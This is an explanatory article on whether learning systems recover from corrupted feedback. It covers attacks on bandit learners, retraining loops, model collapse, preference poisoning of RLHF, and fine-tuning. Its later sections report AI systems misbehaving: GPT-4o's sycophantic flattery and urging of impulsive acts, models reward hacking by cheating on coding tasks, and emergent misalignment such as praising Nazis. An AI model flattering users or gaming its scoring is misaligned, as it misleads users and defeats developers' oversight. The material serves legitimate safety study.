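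Gupta and colleagues' learner works in epochs of increasing length. It uses only the previous epoch's data to decide how often to try each option, and it never drops an option. Corruption $C$ in an epoch of $N$ rounds can shift the measured averages by only about $2C/N$. With $K$ options, the next epoch is at most $4K$ times as long, so the damage carried into it is of order $KC$. In the proof, the effect of a corrupted epoch then shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch.

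A regret bound also limits how long the learner can stay on the wrong option. With a gap of 0.1 in average reward, each unit of regret allows ten rounds at the worse restaurant. The bound doesn't specify when those rounds occur, but it rules out lock-in over a long run if the corruption is small compared with the total number of rounds.

No learner can guarantee that its loss grows more slowly than the corruption. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two options, where one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. If an attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds, the learner can only guess and will lose $C/2$ on average.

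This protection can itself lose the learner many likes. In a run of a million rounds, with the constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the learner would try each restaurant about 9,000 times in the first epoch and lose about 900 likes as a result. By comparison, UCB lost about 330 likes while waiting to recover from 50 forgeries, and about 40,000 likes after 100 forgeries. A practical version could presumably use smaller constants, but the guarantee might no longer hold.

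### Who moves first

These results are consistent with Jun and colleagues' attack, which needs little corruption, because the learners and the attackers are different. Jun and colleagues' attack works on standard learners. Lykouris and colleagues' guarantee is for a learner that chooses partly at random, and for an attacker who must decide on the changes before seeing the choice. This attacker can't corrupt only the rare rounds in which the learner tries a suppressed option. To keep that option looking bad, the attacker has to corrupt its reward in every round, and this corruption counts toward $C$ even when the learner chooses something else.

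Having to move first doesn't handicap an attacker against UCB, because anyone who knows the rule and the past ratings can predict UCB's next choice. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) notes that corruption beyond the order of $\log T$ can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to $T$, which means the algorithm keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

Robust learners are also more vulnerable when the attacker can see their choices. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) find that if the attacker sees the choice first and the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget, corruption of order $\sqrt{T}$ can be enough to ruin the learner. If the attacker must commit before the learner chooses, ruining the learner takes corruption proportional to $T$.

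Learning algorithms do much better when they are given the attacker's budget. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study options described by $d$ features, whose rewards are weighted sums of those features. The weights can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the attacker sees the choice and the true reward. Algorithms for such problems usually divide each reward by the probability of choosing that option, to make up for options they rarely try. If an algorithm tries an option in 1 per cent of rounds, a false reward for it is multiplied by 100, so an attacker can save the whole budget for those rounds.

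Di and Gu replace this estimate with one that limits how much a rare observation can count. Up to logarithmic factors, their regret is at most

$$\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$$

The first term is the best known rate without corruption, and no learner can improve on the order of the second. But the operator has to set $C$ beforehand, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that exceeds it. For a continuous range of options, the method's computing time also grows exponentially with $d$.

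### Forgetting the attack, and everything else

A simpler defence is to forget old ratings. A sliding window uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. Discounting gives a rating that is $s$ rounds old a weight of $\gamma^s$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so the total weight of all ratings never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, that limit equals 1,000 full-weight ratings.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated ordinary UCB and forgetful versions of it with three options over 10,000 rounds. The first option succeeded 50 per cent of the time. The third succeeded 40 per cent of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. A campaign of fake praise that starts and then stops would give a learner similar feedback. Ordinary UCB switched to the third option quickly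 but took very long to switch back, whereas the forgetful versions adapted quickly both times. Going by averages alone, an option that succeeds 90 per cent of the time for 2,000 rounds needs about 8,000 rounds at 40 per cent before its average falls to 50 per cent.

Forgetting worsens performance even if nobody attacks. The table applies discounting to the restaurants by using weighted rating counts in the UCB score. The last column assumes that the forgeries arrive all at once.

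| Memory | First return after 100 forged dislikes | Visits to the worse restaurant without an attack | Forged dislikes that lower an established average from 0.6 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, after a million rounds | 400,000 rounds | 0.25% | 200,000 |
| 10,000 ratings | 6,200 rounds | 9% | 1,800 |
| 1,000 ratings | 1,100 rounds | 25% | 150 |

The learner with the shortest memory recovers hundreds of times faster than the one that keeps all its data, but a small new attack can undo what it has learned. It also never has enough data to identify the better restaurant reliably, so it loses about 25,000 likes per million rounds. Ordinary UCB loses 40,000 likes after 100 forgeries but only 330 after 50, so the short memory is worthwhile against the larger attack but not the smaller one.

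Some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Garivier and Moulines proved that if a learner has regret $R$ in a world that never changes, then (within a broad range of $R$) there is a world with two changes in which its regret is at least

$$c\,\frac{T}{R}$$

for a constant $c$ that depends on the rewards. The less a learner explores options that look bad, the longer it can miss a real improvement in one of them. When real changes are limited in total size, Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that sliding windows, discounting and periodic resets all achieve the best possible order of worst-case regret.

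Resets also force an attacker to supply more false feedback to keep long-term control, because the learner tries every option again after each reset. Yang, Liu and Lai, in *Stochastic Bandits with Non-stationary Rewards*, nevertheless found attacks that steer such learners almost all the time. In one of their examples, the bound on the amount of false feedback needed over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{0.88}$, which is slower than the number of rounds but far faster than the logarithmic growth for attacks on standard learners. If the attacker leaves, the next full reset erases the learner's false records along with its honest ones.

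How much a learner should forget depends on whether a drop in ratings is false or real. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) distinguishes corrupted feedback about a fixed truth from lasting changes in the truth itself. A restaurant's ratings may fall because of bots or because its chef has left, and the ratings may look the same in both cases. Gupta and colleagues' learner is designed for a fixed truth, so it can forget old epochs while making each new one longer. Late epochs contain many ratings, which protects the learner against small attacks but would also make it slow to detect that the chef had left.

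### False human preferences

Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. In the corresponding dueling bandit problem, the learner receives comparisons instead of rewards. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) describes an earlier learner for this problem with a guarantee much like those for false rewards: its extra regret is proportional to the number of false comparisons.

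*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attack on the training of language models. The attacker reverses some of the judgements in a set of comparisons that developers collected before training. The attacker can't add comparisons, so the difficulty is choosing which judgements to reverse.

Recovery depends on whether the system keeps collecting people's judgements. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer answer A to answer B, and an attacker reverses 101 of their judgements, so that A trails 499 to 501. If the system keeps collecting honest comparisons, A should regain its majority after slightly more than ten new ones, on average. If the dataset is fixed, B stays ahead however many times developers train on it.

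## Does repeated retraining settle on a good model?

A bandit algorithm updates after every rating. Developers of larger systems usually collect data for weeks or months, then train a new model on it to replace the old one. The old model influences the data collected while it is in use. For example, a video recommender puts clips with a long predicted watching time near the top of the feed, and people watch them for longer partly because they are at the top. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when acting on them changes the outcome.

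### A push that shrinks or grows

Let $\theta$ be the number of minutes a recommender expects people to spend on a clip. The clip's own appeal accounts for $\mu$ minutes, and its position in the feed adds $s$ minutes for every minute predicted. The next model, trained on the resulting data, predicts

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + s\,\theta_t$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $s = 0.8$, the prediction settles at $\mu/(1-s) = 10$ minutes. If bots push it to 15 and then leave, the next three models predict 14, 13.2 and 12.56. Each retraining multiplies the remaining gap from 10 by $s$, so the strength of the feedback determines whether the effect of an attack fades and how quickly.

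| Feedback $s$ | Gap between the attacked model and its undisturbed copy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | halves every round |
| 0.8 | halves about every 3 rounds |
| 0.95 | halves about every 14 rounds |
| 1 | never changes |
| 1.1 | doubles about every 7 rounds |

Feedback can also be negative. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam may not form. With negative feedback, the error changes sign at each retraining but still shrinks toward zero if $s$ is above −1.

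Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that an operator can calculate where retraining will settle from three successive models, without waiting for the gap to close. In the example, the predictions of 15, 14 and 13.2 fall by 1 and then 0.8, so $s$ is 0.8. This gives $\mu = 14 - 0.8 \times 15 = 2$ and a resting point of 10. The calculation fails if the attack is still going on or viewers' habits are changing for other reasons.

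Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. It depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data change when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the error that training minimises) changes with the model or the data. Strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature the loss can have, which guarantees a single minimum. Retraining converges to one stable model from any starting point if

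$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so an attacked model and its undisturbed copy come together at least that fast. In the clip example, with half the squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of $s$.

If any of the three assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so with each retraining the model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also stresses that the guarantee needs all three assumptions. Neural networks generally violate strong convexity, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although they may still settle in practice.

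Retraining can converge in more cases if developers keep older data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves this for methods that reuse datasets from earlier rounds. For example, if each clip model trains on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, retraining settles even at $s = -1.2$, where ordinary retraining swings ever more widely. But at $s = 0.8$, the half-life of an attack's effect rises from 3.1 to 4.7 rounds, because the older data still reflect the attack.

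Limited data cause a different problem. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that with a fixed number of samples per round, the model never stops fluctuating around the stable point. At $s = 0.8$ the variance of these fluctuations is 2.8 times the ordinary sampling error. One remedy they propose is to penalise changes to the model more heavily each round. By round 100 this would make the model very hard to attack, since one round of data could move it only about 1 per cent of the way to a new value. It would also make damage very hard to undo, because at $s = 0.8$ any displacement left at round 100 would not halve until about round 3,200.

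### Stable models and best models

A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data it generates. But another model might have an even lower error on the data that it would generate. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which could stand for a borrower who either repays or defaults.

A bank predicts that a share $\tfrac12+\theta$ of one group will repay, and $\tfrac12-\theta$ of another group of the same size. It charges the second group more interest, which causes some defaults, so the shares that actually repay are $\tfrac12 \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$. Retraining follows the same rule as for clips, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $s$. If $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $\theta$ settles at 0.267. The bank then correctly predicts that 76.7 per cent of the first group will repay.

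The average squared error is lowest, however, at

$$\theta = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon} = 0.4$$

This model predicts 90 per cent for the first group, of whom 80 per cent repay. That prediction is too high, but the model also pushes the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each borrower easier to predict. The error falls from 0.179 to 0.170, and repayment in the second group falls from 23.3 to 20 per cent. The model is "best" for the bank's predictions, but borrowers in the second group would be better off with the stable model.

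Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can even be the worst one possible. In a business version of their example, a publisher chooses a slant $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and its audience comes to lean $0.75\,\theta$. The profit is the slant times the lean, minus $\theta^2/2$. A publisher with a slant of 1 earns 0.25, but because its audience leans 0.75, a slant of 0.75 appears most profitable. Once the publisher adopts that slant, the audience's lean falls to 0.56, and retraining lowers the slant to match. Repeated retraining brings the slant toward zero, where the profit is zero, lower than at any other slant.

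This case meets the convergence condition, and each new model is the best one for the data it was trained on. If an attack pushed the publisher from 0 to 1, retraining would return it to 0, leaving it worse off. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a limit on the distance between stable and best models, but in this example that limit covers the publisher's whole range.

Stable and best do coincide in one useful case. Kabra and Patel show that they are the same if the model changes only the average of the data and the loss is a squared distance. If a one-unit change in the model also changes the spread of the data by $\sigma$, the error of the stable model exceeds the lowest possible error by a fraction

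$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-s)^2}$$

At $s = 0.8$, a $\sigma$ of just 0.1 makes the error 25 per cent higher than necessary.

### Strong feedback

According to Hardt, even when the model's influence is too strong for the usual theorem to apply, retraining can still find the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, such as a clip's own appeal, provided that something limits the size of the predictions. One way to limit them is to add a penalty $\delta\theta^2$ to the squared error, which divides every update by $1+\delta$. Retraining then converges whenever $|s| < 1+\delta$. With $s = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1$, for instance, each round removes a quarter of an attack's remaining effect.

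The penalty distorts the predicted minutes but keeps them in proportion to each clip's appeal, so the clips are still ranked correctly. If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This works for positive feedback of any strength. If 90 per cent of a click reflects a clip's position and 10 per cent its quality, the error in the predictions' relative sizes shrinks by at least about a tenth per round.

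These results are less informative about clips that differ in how strongly position affects them. A conspiracy clip with an appeal of 2 minutes and feedback of 0.8 settles at 10 minutes, while a documentary with an appeal of 4 minutes and feedback of 0.5 settles at 8. Retraining therefore ranks the less appealing clip first, and it returns to that ranking after any attack. Hardt's formulas cover this case, and he notes that the stable predictions need not correspond to the original quality.

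He also assumes that every item keeps some viewers, however few, so that evidence about it keeps coming in.

### When users stop asking

Chatbot users can remove the evidence themselves. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system and users with the same goal. The users adapt their prompts to the system's responses, but a prompt doesn't fully reveal what its author wants. The developers retrain greedily, with no exploration.

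The study finds that repeated retraining can fail in two ways. In every instance of the problem, there is a positive probability that the system settles on a poor outcome although a better equilibrium exists. In some instances, the system ends strictly worse than it began, and a tiny change to the problem would not prevent this. A positive probability can be very small, so the first result rules out a guarantee of reaching the better equilibrium but does not show that failure is common.

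If users and developers share a goal and take turns making changes, each knowing exactly how the other behaves, neither will make a change that hurts both. Outcomes can get worse only if either side acts on incomplete or outdated evidence, or if both change at the same time.

An attack could cause a failure like this. Suppose a chatbot has 100 regular users. Sixty want short answers, and 40 want long ones and add "in detail" to their prompts. Long answers to "in detail" prompts have 200 likes and no dislikes. Bots then submit 200 dislikes for long answers to these prompts and 200 likes for short ones. Likes now make up 50 per cent of the ratings for long answers and 100 per cent for short ones, so the next model answers everything briefly.

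It would take 201 honest dislikes to bring the score of short answers below 50 per cent, after which the next model would go back to long ones. But if each of the 40 users gives up after three attempts, they submit only 120 dislikes, and the score stops at 62.5 per cent. Nobody types "in detail" any more because the words have no effect. The chatbot now satisfies 60 users instead of 100, and the developers see no complaints.

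New users could help the model recover, since 27 newcomers who each tried three times would supply the missing dislikes. A growing service might therefore recover from an attack that would permanently damage one with a fixed set of users. Occasionally giving a long answer anyway would also help, as exploration does for bandit algorithms.

Testing a better model on these users may not show that it is better. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that if people have learned not to send prompts the old model handled badly, a comparison of the old and new models will include few such prompts. A model can also raise its average score by causing users to stop sending difficult prompts. If the 40 dissatisfied users left, the chatbot's satisfaction rate would rise from 60 to 100 per cent.

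Users can leave a platform more easily when it has competitors. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies several platforms that each learn from the people who choose them. A platform that improves for its existing users can become less attractive to everyone else, so it receives even less data about them. In some cases the platforms almost surely end up with models that are arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though good models exist.

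Retraining more often does not reliably prevent manipulation. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models people who adapt to automated decisions about credit or jobs, and finds that faster retraining can lead to states where unqualified applicants who game the system prevail.

### Training on a model's own output

Language models also affect their successors' data by filling the web with text. The simplest generative model to retrain this way is a bell curve. Developers estimate its mean and variance from 100 real data points, draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, fit the next curve to those, and repeat. Points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so each fit loses 1 per cent of the variance on average. After about 69 generations, half the variance is gone on average, and rare values have become rarer. The standard correction for this bias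 keeps the average variance over many runs constant, but a typical run still loses half its variance in about 69 generations. The average stays constant because the variance grows enough in a few runs to offset the losses in the others.

Shumailov and colleagues named this kind of degradation model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical model of language, that model collapse always happens when training uses only synthetic data. Nothing returns the mean to its true value either, so if an attacker shifts one generation's data, all later generations inherit the shift, as in the clip example at $s = 1$.

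Most developers, however, keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Models trained on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

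GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment, so it tests whether keeping the original data helps, not whether human writing does. Keeping the original data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

A linear model explains the difference. If data are replaced, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error grows without limit. If data accumulate, generation $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ as much as the first, and

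$$1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

The error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model. Dey and Donoho (2024) extended this result beyond the linear case in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share vanishes. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse", for which Schaeffer and colleagues count eight definitions in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). *Strong Model Collapse* finds that training on a mixture gives worse results than training on an equal amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next. A model's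 error can stay somewhat higher than it would be with purely real data without continuing to grow.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) is a theoretical study of models fitted by maximum likelihood, a standard method. Under common assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data falls toward zero, provided that the number of samples grows slowly with the number of generations. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, although the examples that prove this are artificial.

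A model can avoid collapse without recovering from an attack. *Strong Model Collapse* counts any data that deviate from the real distribution as synthetic, which would include poisoned data, and accumulation only dilutes such data. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 clean documents and adds 1,000 written by its current model every round. If an attacker shifts the first added batch by one unit, the average of the whole collection shifts by half a unit, and so does the next model. That model writes documents with the same half-unit shift, so the average stays there in every later round. An attack on the tenth batch would shift the average by only one eleventh of a unit, but the shift would last just as long.

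New real data can remove the shift. Hardt worked out how fast this happens when developers have unlimited samples.

| Training data | Displacement after the attack |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | stays the same |
| Everything so far, with no new real data | diluted once, then stays the same |
| Latest output plus 10% new real data | halves about every 7 rounds |
| Everything so far, with 10% of each addition real | halves when the collection is about 1,000 times as old |

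Keeping all the data protects a model against collapse but makes it extremely slow to recover. A company in this position could delete old synthetic text and keep the original documents and anything new from the real world, but it would have to know which text was synthetic.

Models also train on each other's output. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Others' Outputs?* (Vu et al., 2026) finds that this can give a model concepts missing from its own training data, but can also make models perform more alike on shared tasks. Another model's output can help a manipulated model recover only if the same attack hasn't affected the other model too.

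### Beliefs that return as evidence

Real data can lose their value as an anchor if the people who produce them take their views from the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes a loop in which users choose the outputs they like, developers train the next model on those choices, and seeing the outputs changes what users like. In that loop, a fixed set of earlier real data is one of the few things that stay the same.

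Qiu and colleagues make a stronger claim. Their lock-in hypothesis is that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, where people count the same evidence twice, this happens when $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, the product of group size and mutual trust, is above 1.

Under their equations, this lock-in lasts only as long as the trust does. When the product is 1.1, the group's borrowed confidence grows by about 5 per cent per round and soon outweighs the slow, steady supply of new measurements. If people then trusted the language model less and the product fell to 0.9, that confidence would shrink by about 5 per cent per round, and the measurements would eventually outweigh it. The effect of a hundred rounds of too much trust would take very roughly another hundred rounds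 to wear off.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that had read and summarised all their opinions. Over the rounds the opinions bunched together, and on every topic they ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

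The simulation gave its agents no new evidence, which is the main thing that could have corrected them. The agents were also all copies of one small model, so a bias built into that model might explain their final opinions. Comparing them with agents whose authority received none of their opinions would show how much the feedback loop contributed.

For evidence about people, the researchers used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models on a free website. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend bent downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users estimated that new versions reduced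 all six measures of variety, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant, and the main one was not ($p = 0.07$).

The range of messages people send can narrow even if their beliefs stay as varied as before. People may ask about different things because they have discovered what a new version does well, a kind of adaptation that *When Both Sides Adapt* describes. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence preliminary. They also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data. The threshold may also be harder to reach in large populations than it looks, because people tend to give each member less weight as a group grows.

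They propose randomised experiments in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers. If researchers kept surveying participants after removing the extension, they could also see whether any narrowing of views reverses.

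## Can bad behaviour learned by a language model be trained out?

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. When users' ratings are part of the reward, users can change the model.

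In April 2025, ordinary user ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, without any attack. After an update to its GPT-4o model, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

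The update did well in most tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from usage and feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

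GPT-4o did not correct itself; OpenAI replaced it with an older version. More training on the same ratings might have made it worse, since the trial users had liked it. Restoring a saved version works reliably if developers have one from before the damage, but it also removes whatever was good in the update. It doesn't fix the ratings either, so OpenAI also set out to revise how it collects and uses feedback.

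### Fixed and moving references

Developers can limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model by subtracting a penalty for differing from a reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reference is usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning started, but can also be a later checkpoint (a saved version of the model in training). For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

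$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for the reference model, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero only when the two models behave identically.

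*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the best solution. If $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, then at the maximum

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)-\lambda-\beta}{\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model flatters in response to a certain prompt with probability 0.10 and answers plainly otherwise. Corrupted feedback adds a reward of 1 for flattery, and the penalty weight is 0.5. This multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, raising them from 0.11 to 0.82, which is a probability of 0.45. More training on the same feedback doesn't raise the probability further, because the formula always starts from the reference model's odds. When the feedback becomes neutral, both answers earn the same reward and the best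 solution is the reference model itself, so the probability of flattery returns to 0.10.

The result is different if developers replace the reference with the current model after each round.

| Round | Reward for flattery | Flattery with a fixed reference | Flattery with a moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
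| 4 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With a moving reference, neutral feedback leaves flattery at 0.86 because the penalty now keeps the model close to its own corrupted behaviour. Returning flattery to 0.10 takes as much opposite feedback as the attacker supplied. An attack's effect also never faded in the previous section's clip example when the feedback strength was exactly 1.

Developers may still have good reasons to move the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds with a moving reference have the same solution as one round with the penalty weight divided by $k$, but in its experiments, moving the reference improved the model's true performance more than lowering the weight did. Developers who move the reference can keep a copy of the original in case they need to return the model to it.

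Anchoring a model to a fixed reference has limits. The reference acts only during training, so if developers stop training when flattery is at 0.45, flattery stays at that level. The reference also pulls the model away from useful lessons once nothing rewards them. In practice, training only approximates the best solution, so a model may return to the reference slowly or incompletely, especially when the penalty is small.

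Small penalties also do little to stop the initial damage. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. Exploiting flaws in the scoring like this is known as reward hacking. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to cheat at most of these settings. By the formula, a reward of 1 with a weight of 0.02 multiplies the odds of cheating by $e^{50}$. (Training algorithms often rescale rewards, so this is only a rough guide.)

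A habit can also spread when developers keep training on a faulty reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. In *Where the goblins came from*, the company traced this to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures. The personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI's warning that behaviours learned through reinforcement learning may not stay in the condition that produced them.

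Employees reported the frequent mentions of goblins, and OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward. The company caught the flattery within days, but mentions of goblins became more common over several generations of models, presumably because a single mention in an answer does no harm.

### A little good training

Models can also learn bad behaviour without reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that follows narrow training.

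Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that this kind of misalignment could be surprisingly easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, 0.1 per cent of its answers to a set of test prompts were misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

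To find out why, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity down into millions of features and looked for those that had become more active after the bad training. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the badly trained models. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that bad examples amplify the villainous ones. This could explain why so few good examples are needed, since they would only have to weaken those characters again.

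Other models have recovered too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) damaged three open models with 12 kinds of bad training, then tried 12 kinds of good training on each. Misalignment was low afterwards in most cases, whether or not the good data resembled the bad.

Many models may learn little bad behaviour in the first place. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training early avoided it and kept 93 per cent of task performance on average.

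Some of the apparent repair may come from irrelevant features of the training data, such as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it didn't return during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They used one model for the main experiment, so it's unclear how far length explains the repair seen in other studies.

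On a broader set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training in the original subject undoes the bad lesson, whereas training in another subject mainly stops it from spreading.

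### The pull of pretraining

Training in good behaviour can be just as easy to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring, connected to a soft spring that represents the much smaller set of examples that teach good behaviour. New training pulls on both, but the soft spring stretches more, meaning that the good behaviour changes more than the behaviour learned in pretraining.

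In their theorem, a small amount of conflicting data worsens a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data worsens on the order of 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The theorem treats the model as having trained on all the data together, but developers train in stages, and the most recent examples may affect the model more than their number suggests.

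Ji and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Copies trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. The decline later slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models having come close to their pretraining behaviour. In similar tests, larger models and those with more pretraining declined faster at first.

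This restoring force could help after an attack on fine-tuning, but it would remove the good behaviour a model learned in fine-tuning along with the bad. If an attacker had corrupted the pretraining data, it would pull the model back towards the bad behaviour. It also can't repair a model that nobody is training, because the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) then stay the same.

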